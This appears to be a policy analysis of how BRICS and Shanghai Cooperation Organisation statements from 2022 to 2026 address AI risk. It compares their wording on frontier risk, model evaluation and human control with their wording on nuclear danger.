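# AI safety in the statements of BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation

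## BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and how their statements are made

BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) are two groups of mostly non-Western states that hold yearly summits and publish joint positions on world affairs. China, Russia, India and Iran belong to both. Since 2023 both groups have also taken positions on artificial intelligence (AI), at first in passing and from 2025 in separate documents. AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. A worldwide agreement on the most capable systems would mean little without China, and observers disagree about whether the two blocs would help or hinder such an agreement. Much of the evidence is in the blocs' own statements, and any member can strike out a phrase when they are drafted.

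### BRICS

BRICS is named after the initials of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. *India's BRICS Challenge* (Mohan, 2026) dates the coalition of the first four to 2009 and South Africa's entry to 2010. According to *Managing Divergence* (Sahai, 2026), the members first wanted a larger say in global finance, above all in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Their most solid joint creation is the New Development Bank, which lends for infrastructure and clean energy. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined after an invitation in 2023, and Indonesia had joined by the Rio de Janeiro summit of July 2025, bringing the number of undisputed members to ten.

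Sources count either ten or eleven BRICS members because Saudi Arabia's status is unclear. It was invited in 2023 with the other invited countries, but in June 2026 Sahai wrote that it had still not formally accepted, although it takes part in the group's discussions. TimesLIVE's *Saudi Arabia sits on fence over Brics with eye on vital ties* (2025) linked the delay to the kingdom's wish not to upset the United States during talks on nuclear and technology deals. The BRICS website nevertheless listed Saudi Arabia as a member. In September 2026, DW's *India looks to steer BRICS away from anti-Western turn* (2026) still called its status "somewhat ambiguous".

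BRICS also has partner countries, a category that BRICS (2024) endorsed in its Kazan Declaration. In the Rio Declaration, BRICS (2025) welcomed ten of them: Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. Partners join meetings and projects, but the declarations are issued in the name of the members' leaders.

BRICS has no charter and no secretariat. Sahai notes that it also lacks defined rules for admitting members or reaching consensus. One country chairs the group for a calendar year, hosts the summit and runs the drafting of its statements. Russia chaired in 2024, Brazil in 2025 and India in 2026. China will chair in 2027 and host the nineteenth summit (Zhang, 2026, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*). The order of rotation has been unsettled since the group grew. In May 2026 the foreign ministers were still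 discussing proposals for it, along with an online archive of BRICS documents that was not yet in operation.

### The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation

The SCO is legally an international organisation. It grew out of talks on border security between China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, and took its present form in June 2001, when Uzbekistan joined them. According to *India SCO Cooperation*, by India's Ministry of External Affairs, India and Pakistan joined in 2017, Iran in 2023 and Belarus in 2024, which brings the membership to ten. Its founding treaty, the *Charter of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, dates from 2002. It came into force on 19 September 2003, according to its entry in the United Nations treaty series, *Charte de l'Organisation de Shanghai pour la coopération* (2002).

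Under the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's Charter, the heads of state are the supreme body and meet once a year. Foreign ministers prepare the summit, and national coordinators manage daily business. A permanent secretariat in Beijing drafts proposals and supervises how decisions are carried out. The chair usually rotates in the Russian alphabetical order of the members' names. Kyrgyzstan handed it to Pakistan at the Bishkek summit on 1 September 2026, and Pakistan holds it until the next summit in 2027.

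The SCO is merging its two categories of non-member states, observers and dialogue partners. India's foreign ministry lists two observers, Afghanistan and Mongolia, and fifteen dialogue partners. The leaders decided on the merger at Tianjin in 2025, as Interfax's *Laos receives SCO partner status* (2025) reported, but Interfax's *Laos formally given status of SCO dialogue partner* (2026) shows that the label "dialogue partner" was still in use the following July. At Bishkek the leaders signed a protocol to the Charter that creates the new "SCO Partner" category, according to BelTA's *SCO leaders sign documents on cooperation at Bishkek summit* (2026). All ten members must ratify the protocol, according to the Pakistani institute IPD, which keeps an online reference work on the SCO. Under the existing SCO rules, dialogue partners do not prepare or sign the organisation's documents and take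 no part in its decisions.

Several states are members of one bloc and partners of the other. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan are SCO members and BRICS partners. Egypt and the UAE are BRICS members and SCO dialogue partners, and Saudi Arabia is also an SCO dialogue partner. Pakistan belongs only to the SCO, while Brazil, South Africa, Ethiopia and Indonesia belong only to BRICS.

### How consensus works

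Both blocs decide by consensus, which means that a text passes if no member objects. In the SCO this is a treaty rule under Article 16 of the Charter, which says that the organisation's bodies take decisions without a vote. A member that disagrees with part of a decision may record its opinion without blocking the whole, and a member may stay out of a cooperation project while the others go ahead. Similarly, IPD reports that the Bishkek Declaration names the eight members that support China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, and that India is not among them.

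BRICS reaches consensus by custom, without a written procedure. Ahmad (2026) describes the drafting in *How India Bridged Iran-UAE Divide To Secure BRICS Joint Declaration*, based on interviews with Indian diplomats. Work may start six months before the summit. The chair's foreign ministry sets up drafting groups by subject, and senior officials combine their texts into one draft. They also prepare alternative wording, which the diplomats call "squirrel paragraphs", for sentences that another country may reject. The draft then goes to the sherpas, the officials who negotiate for each leader. Usually 90 to 95 per cent of the wording is settled before foreign ministers see it.

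Disagreement over the remaining few per cent of a text can prevent a joint statement. BRICS foreign ministers met in New Delhi on 14 and 15 May 2026, during the war that the United States and Israel were fighting with Iran. According to *The Delhi Meeting* in India's World, Iran's foreign minister asked the group to condemn the American and Israeli strikes and accused the UAE, another member, of direct involvement in them. The UAE's representative rejected the charge and accused Iran of trying to justify "terrorist attacks" on Gulf states. The ministers found no wording that both could accept, so they issued no joint statement. India instead issued a chair's statement, in which the presiding country summarises the meeting on its own responsibility. This is the usual fallback when members cannot agree.

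The resulting *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026) runs to 63 paragraphs. Paragraph 21 records "differing views among some members" on the Middle East. Footnotes to the paragraphs on Gaza and on shipping in the Red Sea record that "a member" had reservations. In paragraph 49, the ministers undertook to implement the leaders' 2025 statement on AI. That paragraph carries no footnote or other recorded objection, but it too was issued in a document of lower standing because members disagreed over a war.

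It is debatable how much lower the document's status is than a joint statement's. Lokmat Times' *BRICS Ministers found common ground despite differences* quoted an Indian official as saying that members had agreed on almost everything, and TV BRICS's *BRICS Ministers of Foreign Affairs adopt joint statement following meeting* called the document a joint statement. Paragraph 49 seems to be good evidence that no minister objected to the AI wording, but weaker evidence that the members promised to follow it, since only India put its name to the document as a whole.

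*BRICS adopts joint declaration, urges 'maximum restraint' in Mideast* (Singh, 2026) reports that the leaders adopted the New Delhi Declaration unanimously on 12 September 2026, four months after their ministers had failed to reach agreement. Ahmad writes that the UAE had wanted the text to name Iran for attacks on Gulf territory, while Iran had wanted it to mention the American and Israeli attacks. The declaration named neither side, and the diplomats credited the SCO's Bishkek text, from eleven days earlier, with showing that this could work. In paragraph 28 of the Chinese version, Xinhua's *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（全文）* (2026), the leaders express deep concern, reaffirm "our respective national positions" and call for restraint.

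Members could reach consensus once the wording was general enough. The need for consensus also pushes sentences about AI towards general wording, and it makes omissions hard to interpret. Every member was willing to accept each sentence in a consensus text, but the published text does not show why a sentence is missing. One member may have refused it, several may have thought it unimportant, or nobody may have proposed it.

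Translation is another, smaller difficulty with SCO statements. The SCO's official languages are Russian and Chinese, and the Secretariat marks its English version of the Bishkek Declaration as unofficial. IPD found a passage where the Chinese and English versions differ. In the Chinese, members want the question of Iranian banks joining the SCO's banking consortium resolved soon, while in the English they welcome the integration of Iran's designated bank. English will become an official language under the Bishkek protocol, but until then an argument that depends on a single English word in an SCO text is weak.

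### What each kind of document binds anyone to

A *leaders' declaration* is the long document that closes a summit and covers every field from trade to health. CADE's *BRICS Leaders Agree on Joint Approach to Technology, Finance, and Global Challenges* counts 126 commitments in the Rio declaration. These commitments are political, so a government that ignores one breaks no law, and BRICS has no body to which another member could complain.

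A *stand-alone leaders' statement* comes from the same leaders as a declaration, under the same consensus rule, and has no more legal force. Because it deals with one subject, it can go into more detail than a paragraph in a declaration. The leaders issued one on AI at the Rio summit.

A *ministerial text* ranks below a leaders' text and mostly repeats or carries forward what the leaders have agreed. For example, in a joint media statement of 26 September 2025, the BRICS foreign ministers reaffirmed their commitment to implementing the Rio decisions, which include the AI statement (BRICS, 2025). A *chair's statement* commits at most the country that issues it, although the other members may agree with nearly all of it.

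An *intergovernmental memorandum* is an agreement that governments sign. Its wording determines whether it creates legal duties, and many memoranda only list areas of cooperation. The SCO has prepared one on AI, but accounts of its status differ. IPD reads the Bishkek Declaration to mean that the memorandum has yet to be signed, and BelTA's report on the summit documents does not mention it. BelTA does report that the members agreed on a concept for regional data centres, computing capacity and an AI industry.

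A *working-group paper* comes from officials and experts. It is advice and binds nobody until ministers or leaders adopt it. In the SCO, ministries may set up expert groups under Article 8 of the Charter.

The SCO Charter gives the organisation's documents somewhat more force than BRICS documents have. Members promise to carry out in good faith the obligations arising from documents adopted within the organisation. They can suspend and eventually expel a state that systematically fails to meet these obligations, and that state cannot veto the decision. But members implement decisions through their own national law (Article 17) and settle disputes by consultation (Article 22), with no court or arbitrator. A sentence in which leaders merely "note" or "support" something also creates no obligation to enforce.

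The main texts on AI, or with passages on it, are these:

| Date | Bloc | Text | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | BRICS | Plan for an AI study group, Johannesburg summit | Announcement |
| 23 October 2024 | BRICS | Kazan Declaration | Leaders' declaration |
| June 2025 | SCO | Chengdu roadmap on AI cooperation | Cooperation plan |
| 6 July 2025 | BRICS | Rio de Janeiro Declaration | Leaders' declaration |
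| 6 July 2025 | BRICS | Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence | Stand-alone leaders' statement |
| 1 September 2025 | SCO | Tianjin Declaration | Leaders' declaration |
| 1 September 2025 | SCO | Heads of state's statement on AI cooperation | Stand-alone leaders' statement |
| 26 September 2025 | BRICS | Joint Media Statement | Ministerial text |
| 15 May 2026 | BRICS | Chair's Statement and Outcome Document | Chair's statement |
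| 1 September 2026 | SCO | Bishkek Declaration | Leaders' declaration |
| 1 September 2026 | SCO | Concept for regional data centres, computing capacity and an AI industry | Cooperation plan |
| 2026, signing date unclear | SCO | Memorandum on AI cooperation | Intergovernmental memorandum |
| 12 September 2026 | BRICS | New Delhi Declaration | Leaders' declaration |

### Three questions for every text

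Diplomatic texts on AI often use words such as "safe", "trustworthy" and "responsible", which can cover anything from a biased hiring tool to a catastrophe. A few narrower terms help to separate these concerns. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier risk* is the danger of very large harm from such models. The harm could come from misuse, such as using a model to help build a biological weapon, or from loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. *Evaluation* is structured testing of a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, before or after release. *Control* is people's practical ability to oversee, correct and stop an AI system.

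From these follow three questions.

1. **Do the signatories name frontier risk?** A reference to misuse on a very large scale or to loss of control counts. A general mention of "risks" does not, and neither do job losses, bias or false information, serious as those are.
2. **Do they ask for evaluation?** They do if they call for tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. A wish that AI should be reliable is too little, because it leaves open how anyone would find out.
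3. **Do they provide for human control?** Here the text has to give people some means of overseeing, correcting or stopping a system, or at least require that such means exist. The phrase "human-centred AI" falls short of this, since it describes whom the technology should serve and leaves open who can switch it off.

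## What BRICS statements say and leave out about AI risk

BRICS leaders set out their position on AI most fully in a stand-alone statement of 21 short guidelines, issued in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025. Ministers and leaders have since referred to it. The leaders ask for human authority over AI systems, protection against misuse and a "prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They do not mention loss of control or catastrophic misuse, and the only independent checks they ask for concern bias.

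### From Johannesburg to Rio

AI came to BRICS summits as a research topic. At Johannesburg in August 2023, China's president Xi Jinping announced that the members had agreed to start an AI study group within the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, a research body on digital infrastructure. He also spoke of fending off risks together and making AI more secure and controllable, but the other members did not sign the wording of his speech. Three years later, the institute was still being built up. In Xinhua's abridged text of the New Delhi Declaration, the leaders encourage every member to nominate a national branch.

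BRICS's *Kazan Declaration* (2024), which the leaders issued at their October 2024 summit under the title "Strengthening Multilateralism for Just Global Development and Security", covers AI as one subject among many. Brazil then took the chair and gave AI its own document. The foreign ministers' meeting in Rio on 28 and 29 April 2025 produced only a chair's statement, BRICS's *Declaração da Presidência da Reunião de Ministros das Relações Exteriores/Relações Internacionais* (2025), but ten weeks later every member accepted the AI statement.

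The AI statement was the first of three documents on specific subjects planned for the summit, according to *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025). In the Rio Declaration, the BRICS leaders list it with a framework on climate finance and a partnership against diseases with social causes. They thus presented AI as one of several development issues.

The leaders also put a shorter version of their position in the general declaration. TASS's *Global AI governance must address needs of all nations* (2025) quoted its opening lines, in which the leaders call AI a "milestone opportunity" and say its governance "should mitigate potential risks and address the needs of all countries". The stand-alone statement opens in almost the same words.

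### Scope and force of the Rio guidelines

The BRICS statement has a preamble and five parts, which cover the United Nations and sovereignty; markets and access to technology; equity and development; ethics and trust; and "the road ahead". Most of what the leaders wrote about risk is in the fourth part. AGI comes second to last among the 21 guidelines.

The strength of the wording is better evidence of priority than a topic's position in the document. The leaders want countries to avoid fragmented and duplicated AI governance "at all costs". They call it "imperative" to safeguard workers' rights. They say that realistic fake text, images and video pose "significant threats", and that AGI in few hands would raise "serious challenges". Nothing they wrote about the safety of AI systems is as emphatic as their wording on fragmentation.

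The guidelines are advisory. The leaders say governments should apply them through domestic law or international frameworks that already bind them, and by developing technical standards in "consensus-based processes". A government could therefore claim to follow every guideline by pointing to its own legislation. The leaders set no deadline and name nobody to check compliance.

They also limit the guidelines "strictly" to non-military uses of AI. Such limits are common. The European Union's AI Act, for example, excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The limit probably also made it easier for members with large armed forces to agree. But the same general-purpose model can have both civilian and military uses. If a company released a model to the public and also sold it to an army, the Rio guidelines would cover the public release but not the army's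 use, even if the model had the same dangerous ability in both. The limit does not explain the omission of loss of control, since operators could also lose control of a civilian system.

### Frontier risk

#### AGI

The guideline on AGI comes closest to addressing the most capable models. Under the heading "A Prudent Approach is Needed Towards AGI", the leaders call it "crucial" that researchers develop AGI ethically and that its deployment be responsible and trusted. They say the aim is to speed up economic growth, especially in emerging markets and developing countries, and to make progress on "pressing economic and social challenges". They also warn that AGI could worsen inequality and create new forms of technological dependence "if concentrated in the hands of a few actors".

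The leaders do not explain what prudence would require. They do not ask any developer to slow down, test a system before release or stop at some level of ability. The danger they describe depends on who owns AGI, so it would remain even if AGI worked perfectly and always obeyed its owners. Giving every country its own AGI would remove that danger, however badly the systems behaved.

The harms that the BRICS leaders link to concentrated control of AGI are inequality, dependence and setbacks to sustainable development. These are serious, but they are economic harms and do not amount to frontier risk. Some writers on AI safety treat concentration itself as a frontier risk, because a small group with sole command of AGI might use it to seize political or military power. The BRICS leaders may have had something like this in mind, and "a few actors" is broad enough to cover governments as well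 as companies, but they do not list it among the harms.

The guideline still matters for a safety agreement, because leaders of countries with very different AI industries agreed that AGI is realistic enough to deserve its own guideline and that it calls for care. They also warn of concentration, which an agreement would bring about if it let only a handful of licensed companies build the most capable models, unless other countries received a share of the benefits or a say in the rules.

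#### Long-term risks

The broadest phrase about danger is in the guideline headed "Safety and Trust must be Inherent to AI Systems". The leaders write that countries must together promote innovation and access while addressing "both immediate and long-term risks", in line with national policies and "security considerations".

"Long-term risks" could include loss of control, but it could equally mean unemployment, dependence on foreign suppliers or the electricity that data centres consume, all of which the leaders raise as concerns elsewhere in the same statement. Delegations could accept the phrase without conceding anything, whether they feared a catastrophe or thought such fears absurd, so it is poor evidence of what they believe.

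The rest of the sentence weakens the phrase further. It lets each government address risks according to its own policies, and so decide for itself which long-term risks are real. States could also invoke "security considerations" to withhold information about their models. Even so, the phrase is the best one in the statement for a diplomat to cite as a mandate for BRICS to discuss loss of control.

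#### Misuse

The leaders are more definite about misuse. They want countries to act together against "malicious uses" of AI, and give fraud, computer attacks, cybercrimes and data manipulation as examples. They do not mention how large the harm could be, though a computer attack on a power grid or a hospital system could do enormous damage. They also do not mention help with biological or chemical weapons, a standard example of catastrophic misuse.

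The leaders also ask developers to design AI systems "in a way that enables effective detection and prevention of misuse". Of the 21 guidelines, this is the closest to a safety requirement on a model itself. A developer could act on it by monitoring how customers use a system and training the system to refuse dangerous requests. The leaders do not ask anyone to confirm that such safeguards work. They also apply the requirement to AI "as well as other information and communications technologies", which treats AI as part of cybersecurity rather than as a separate category.

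The largest social harm the leaders describe comes from false content. They write that realistic fakes may distort public opinion, stir up "social unrest" and weaken trust in public institutions. Their remedies are media education, tools that flag false information, and ethical rules. This concern is about public order, and it would exist even with models far weaker than the best of 2025.

In the Rio statement, BRICS leaders touch on the related topics of AGI, unspecified long-term risk and cybercrime, but they do not name frontier risk itself.

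### Evaluation

#### Audits against bias

The leaders ask for independent checks in one place, the guideline on discriminatory bias. There they call for "robust tools to identify and mitigate errors and negative algorithmic biases" and for independent audit mechanisms that safeguard fairness. They also want standards for assessing the risks from bias, and they want people from different backgrounds to work to make the operation and outputs of models easier to explain.

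An audit of this kind tests how a model behaves. An auditor might give a hiring system two sets of applications that differ only in the applicants' sex and compare the results. So the leaders have accepted that developers should not be the only judges of their own systems, and that judging needs agreed standards. But they have not extended the idea from unfair behaviour to dangerous behaviour.

A later text could extend independent audits from bias to dangerous abilities by adding a few words, but the work would be quite different in practice. A bias auditor can often work from outside with ordinary access to a finished product, whereas testing whether a model can help make a pathogen requires specialists, secure premises and usually access before release. The evaluator also has to try hard to draw out abilities that the model does not show in normal use. A government that welcomes bias audits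 might well refuse to let foreigners run such tests on a national company's best model.

#### Open models

The word "audit" also appears in the guideline on openness, which Cardoso's report for Brazil's public news agency treated as the statement's headline. The leaders encourage open-source development, in which developers publish a system so that others can use and change it. One reason they give is that openness allows researchers, developers and organisations "to scrutinize, audit, and contribute to safe, secure, trusted, and transparent AI systems".

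There is a good safety argument for publishing AI models. Outsiders can study a published model without asking its maker, and a university in a country with no large AI company can take part. But BRICS leaders only want to make such scrutiny possible. They do not require anyone to carry it out, and it would happen only after the model is published.

Openness also makes the guideline on misuse harder to follow. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for fraud or attacks and cut off the user. Once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone with suitable computers can run a private copy that nobody can recall, and can often remove the safeguards with a little more training. The leaders ask for open models and for designs that enable "detection and prevention of misuse", but they do not discuss how to have both.

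The kind of model the leaders favour reduces the conflict. They encourage "resource-efficient, specialized, and open foundational models", which would seldom be at the frontier. But they set no level of ability above which a developer should reconsider publishing a model, so the encouragement applies to the most capable open model as much as to a small one for crop diseases.

#### Standards

Two other guidelines could in time lead to evaluation. The leaders want public authorities, standards organisations and specialised UN agencies to help write technical standards, to ensure "trust, interoperability, safety, and reliability" throughout development. Technical standards often include test methods, and a safety standard is hard to write without one. But the leaders insist in the next sentence that standards must not become barriers to market entry for smaller companies and developing economies.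 A costly test before release could be criticised as such a barrier, unless it applied only to the few companies that build the largest models.

BRICS statements also call for international cooperation on "risk management frameworks", but with the aim of helping poorer countries "effectively leverage AI technologies". This wording covers the care a hospital or ministry should take when adopting an AI system, but not the responsibilities of the system's developer.

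### Human control

The statement is strongest on human control. In the guideline headed "Public Interest Comes First", the leaders promise to foster "a harmonious human-machine relationship, with ultimate authority and oversight from humans". They say AI should continue to be "a powerful tool for augmenting human capabilities". They also promise to "prioritize human supervision, transparency in AI decision-making, and effective accountability mechanisms".

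This goes further than a reference to human-centred AI. People do not have ultimate authority over a system they cannot overrule, so the phrase implies that somebody must be able to correct or stop the system. On a fair reading, the leaders require a means of control, which is enough for a qualified yes.

The qualification is large because the phrase has at least two meanings. One concerns decisions about individuals. If software recommends that an office refuse a pension, an official should review the case and answer for the result. The heading and the words about transparency in decision-making and accountability fit this meaning. The other concerns the system as a whole, which people should be able to shut down even if that would stop it from achieving a goal it was given. The description of AI as a tool fits this meaning better. The leaders do not choose between the two or specify whether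 the developer, the user or the state has authority.

BRICS governments also seem to assume that governments and companies can keep human authority over AI simply by deciding to. The wording that AI "continues to be built" as a tool suggests that the present arrangement only needs to carry on. Researchers who worry about loss of control argue that developers may intend to keep control and still fail, because they do not know how to guarantee the behaviour of a very capable system. If they are right, the Rio statement's promise of human authority needs to be backed by tests, and the statement includes none.

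A passage on education also bears on this problem. The leaders are concerned that "excessive reliance" on AI may affect people's thinking and their "decision-making processes", and they want learners to develop "a strong sense of intellectual autonomy". People who have stopped thinking independently cannot oversee AI well. The leaders do not make that connection, and their remedy is training in digital skills.

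### A word count

International rules for frontier models tend to use a small technical vocabulary. A *threshold* is a level of ability or computing power at which extra precautions begin. An *incident* is an event, such as a serious malfunction, that a developer must report. The table shows how often these and related terms occur in the English text of the Rio AI statement, including headings and other forms of each word. The last three rows are for comparison.

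| Term | Uses | Context |
|---|---|---|
| frontier | 0 | |
| catastrophic | 0 | |
| loss of control | 0 | |
| test | 0 | |
| evaluate | 2 | People judging AI-generated content; people judging online content |
| audit | 2 | Outsiders examining open systems; independent audits against bias |
| threshold | 0 | |
| incident | 0 | |
| AGI | 3 | All in the guideline on a prudent approach |
| safety | 4 | Principles of governance; protection of citizens; technical standards; a heading |
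| risk | 10 | Six general uses; one each on work, culture, bias and malicious use |

Searching the document for "evaluate" could mislead a reader, because both uses of the word refer to people evaluating content, not to anyone evaluating AI models. Under the guideline on education, teachers and learners should acquire the skills "to critically evaluate AI-generated content". Under the guideline on false information, individuals should be able "to better evaluate online content".

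A word count can miss topics that the leaders discussed in other terms. The word "control" does not occur, but the leaders addressed control when they wrote of authority, oversight and supervision. "Assessment", a natural substitute for "evaluation", occurs once, in reference to risks from bias. The missing words "threshold" and "incident" have no such substitutes in the text. The leaders did not describe a point at which stricter rules begin or ask developers to tell anyone when something goes wrong.

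In six of the ten uses of "risk", the leaders do not specify the risk, as in "mitigate potential risks". The other four concern working conditions, the misrepresentation of cultures in training data, bias and malicious use. The leaders could easily have added loss of control to this list if all members had wanted it there.

### What ministers and leaders have added since Rio

The leaders said in 2025 that they would "remain open to revisiting" the guidelines. Later texts point to implementation rather than revision. BRICS foreign ministers backed carrying out the Rio AI statement in September 2025 and again in May 2026.

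In their May text, the ministers put AI's benefits first. The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* summarises their view that AI can create major opportunities for growth and sustainable development, and that countries should cooperate to make AI resources more accessible. Four months later, the leaders opened their passage on AI at New Delhi with the same two points, which suggests that the drafters started from the ministers' wording.

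The New Delhi Declaration of 12 September 2026 has 140 paragraphs, according to Sputnik Türkiye's *140 maddelik BRICS sonuç bildirgesinin tam metni* (2026). The most detailed account of its AI passages is webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation on growth* (2026). According to this account, the leaders want more international cooperation to improve access to AI resources, promote trustworthy AI, foster AI science and "mitigate potential risks". They also commit to implementing the Rio AI statement.

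Much of the remaining AI content is about particular sectors:

- In energy, the leaders see potential for AI in planning, grid management and the use of renewable power.
- In health, they want AI to strengthen preparedness for future emergencies.
- In manufacturing, they note the work of a BRICS centre that helps companies to adopt digital production methods.
- In finance, they welcome exchanges of experience on AI and cybersecurity, and they stress the value of yearly cyber exercises.
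- In education, they encourage "safe, ethical and human-centred use" of new technologies.

Two of these entries describe benefits of AI in areas related to frontier risk. One presents AI as a help against health emergencies, while many safety researchers worry that a very capable model could help someone cause such an emergency. The other presents AI as a way to make electricity grids more efficient and more resilient to cyberattack. The webindia123 account does not indicate that the leaders want anyone to test a model before an operator connects it to a grid.

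The cyber exercises are the nearest thing in the declaration to organised testing, though they test banks and regulators rather than AI models. Officials rehearse attacks on the financial sector, which already has a BRICS "Rapid Information Security Channel". Members can therefore agree to run joint drills and to keep a channel open for security matters.

#### Element by element

The table compares the Rio AI statement with the New Delhi Declaration as webindia123 and Xinhua's abridgement present it. "Not reported" means neither account mentions the element.

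| Element of the Rio statement | In the New Delhi Declaration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The guidelines as a whole | Leaders commit to implementing them | Strengthened |
| Access to AI for developing countries | Access to AI resources; a fair future for the Global South | Repeated |
| Misrepresentation of cultures in training data | Almost the same words | Repeated |
| Fair payment for creators | Fair remuneration, including for AI training | Repeated |
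| Environmental cost of AI | Energy efficiency of AI systems | Repeated in shorter form |
| Immediate and long-term risks | "Potential risks" | Weakened to a general phrase |
| Protection against malicious use | Cybersecurity in finance and energy | Narrowed |
| Ultimate human authority and oversight | "Human-centred" use, in education only | Not reported |
| Prudent approach to AGI | None | Not reported |
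| Independent audits against bias | None | Not reported |
| Open-source models | None | Not reported |
| Limit to non-military uses | None | Not reported |

An element missing from a summary may still be in the declaration. Xinhua's abridgement includes the leaders' praise for the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It omits their congratulations to India on the AI Impact Summit of February 2026, their commitment to the Rio statement and the phrase about mitigating risks, all of which webindia123 reports. Xinhua's English report, which Zhang edited for Guangming Online, has a single sentence on AI, about its "immense opportunities". A reader who relied on either Chinese account would wrongly conclude that the leaders had dropped risk altogether.

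The omission of AGI from Webindia123's account is somewhat more telling. The account is detailed enough to mention a discussion paper on AI and the green economy and the work of a financial technology group, and a sentence on AGI by heads of state would have been more newsworthy than either. The leaders therefore probably did not repeat the AGI guideline. The omission of human oversight is weaker evidence, because a journalist might leave out such a familiar phrase or treat it as part of "human-centred".

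Even if the guidelines on AGI and human authority are absent, the leaders have not withdrawn them, because they committed to implement the Rio statement and so took on all of its guidelines. But these two give a government very little to implement. A ministry can show that it has published a dataset in more languages or trained teachers, but it would struggle to show that it had taken a prudent approach to AGI, since the leaders never described one.

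The general Rio Declaration had the same phrase about mitigating potential risks and left the detail to the separate AI statement. The leaders pointed back to that statement in New Delhi, so the shorter wording should not be read as a retreat. The 2026 declaration is about as vague on risk as the general Rio Declaration and covers more uses of AI. BRICS parliamentarians kept to the same emphasis in New Delhi on 27 October 2026, when they backed equitable access to AI for the Global South, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026).

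#### AI beside nuclear danger

In Xinhua's abridgement of the New Delhi Declaration, the AI paragraph appears under the heading of sustainable and inclusive economic growth. The section on global governance, paragraphs 7 to 22 of Xinhua's full Chinese text, does not mention AI. In paragraph 10 the leaders list "technological change" among the major challenges facing the world, between economic downturn and protectionism, but they do not name a technology.

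Their language about nuclear weapons is quite different. In paragraph 25 they express concern about growing nuclear danger and the risk of nuclear conflict, and call for countries to revive disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation. In paragraph 29 they insist that nuclear safeguards, safety and security must hold at all times, even during armed conflict, to protect people and the environment. Safeguards are International Atomic Energy Agency inspections to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

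So BRICS members can agree on a sentence about catastrophic danger, and on another that supports outside inspection, in the same document and under the same consensus rule. General caution in diplomatic drafting cannot fully explain why they have written nothing comparable about AI. But the nuclear sentences rest on treaties and an inspectorate that are decades old, so the drafters could draw on familiar wording. For frontier models, they would have had to agree on new wording about a danger that governments still dispute.

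## What Shanghai Cooperation Organisation statements say and leave out about AI risk

SCO leaders have written much less about AI risk than BRICS leaders. In Tianjin in September 2025, SCO leaders promised to guard jointly against the risks of AI and make it safer. In Bishkek a year later, they instead rejected the deliberate misuse of AI against people and states. Both times they referred to another document for the practical work, a roadmap in 2025 and a memorandum in 2026. Neither appears to be public.

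### Samarkand and Astana

AI cooperation in the SCO started as joint work between science ministries. In Samarkand on 16 September 2022, ministries from the eight countries then in the organisation, including India, signed the SCO's *Programme of Cooperation on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They wanted AI to raise living standards, stimulate the economy and help ensure "regional and national security" and public order. The programme lists eleven areas of cooperation, from joint research and start-ups to student competitions.

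The ministries did not mention any risk from AI. They mentioned testing once, when describing online platforms that supply data for training and testing AI, so they probably meant the ordinary testing developers do to find out whether a product works. They also agreed to exchange experience on legal and ethical rules for how people interact with AI, but their aim was to encourage its development and use.

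At the Astana summit on 4 July 2024, SCO leaders said in the *Astana Declaration of the Council of Heads of State* (2024) that they were ready to work together to prevent AI risks, in order to keep improving the technology's "safety, accountability, reliability, trust and fairness". TASS reported this under the headline *SCO countries to work on preventing AI risks*, but the declaration has only two sentences on AI, between a paragraph on joint research and one on the creative economy. The leaders did not specify any risk or assign anyone to prevent it.

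### The Chengdu roadmap

In the Samarkand programme, the ministries told their standing working group on science and technology to draw up a roadmap of "concrete practical measures". The leaders date the roadmap to almost three years later, on 12 June 2025 in Chengdu, where the science ministers met that day. China Daily's *SCO ministers reaffirm sci-tech cooperation in Chengdu* (2025) and Xinhua's *SCO members discuss sci-tech cooperation* (2025) covered the meeting but did not mention a roadmap. China's science minister, Yin Hejun, spoke there about tackling technology governance challenges together, but neither article reported any agreement on how to do so.

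Neither the SCO nor any member government appears to have published the roadmap. In an interview with China Daily (2025) that September, the SCO's deputy secretary-general, Oleg Kopylov, said that members had adopted a plan for cooperation on AI development, and that the SCO would connect AI and digital infrastructure and improve the "AI ecosystem". When the heads of government met in Moscow in November 2025, they called for effective implementation of the roadmap and noted a proposal for a 2027 conference in Kazakhstan on AI "in the service of SCO economies", according to the SCO's joint communiqué (2025).

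The roadmap is probably a list of research, training and infrastructure projects, because it implements a programme that contains nothing on risk and officials have described the cooperation in economic terms. The ministries could still have added safety work between 2022 and 2025, but checking this would require the roadmap's text. The roadmap's contents matter because the leaders presented it in Tianjin as their means of dealing with AI's risks.

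### The Tianjin pledge

The Tianjin Declaration of 1 September 2025 contains the fullest sentence on AI risk that SCO leaders have published. In the SCO's Chinese text of the declaration (2025), the leaders say they will keep AI people-centred and directed to good ends, "jointly guard against" its risks, and continuously improve its safety, controllability, reliability, transparency, inclusiveness, trustworthiness and fairness. They support carrying out the Chengdu roadmap "to this end". The English translation in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* follows the Chinese closely.

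The SCO's Russian text of the declaration (2025) is a little weaker. The leaders "noted their readiness" to work together on preventing risks, as they had in Astana, and the sentence is nearly the same as the Astana one, with transparency and inclusiveness added. The declaration has no clause on which of the two official versions prevails if they differ.

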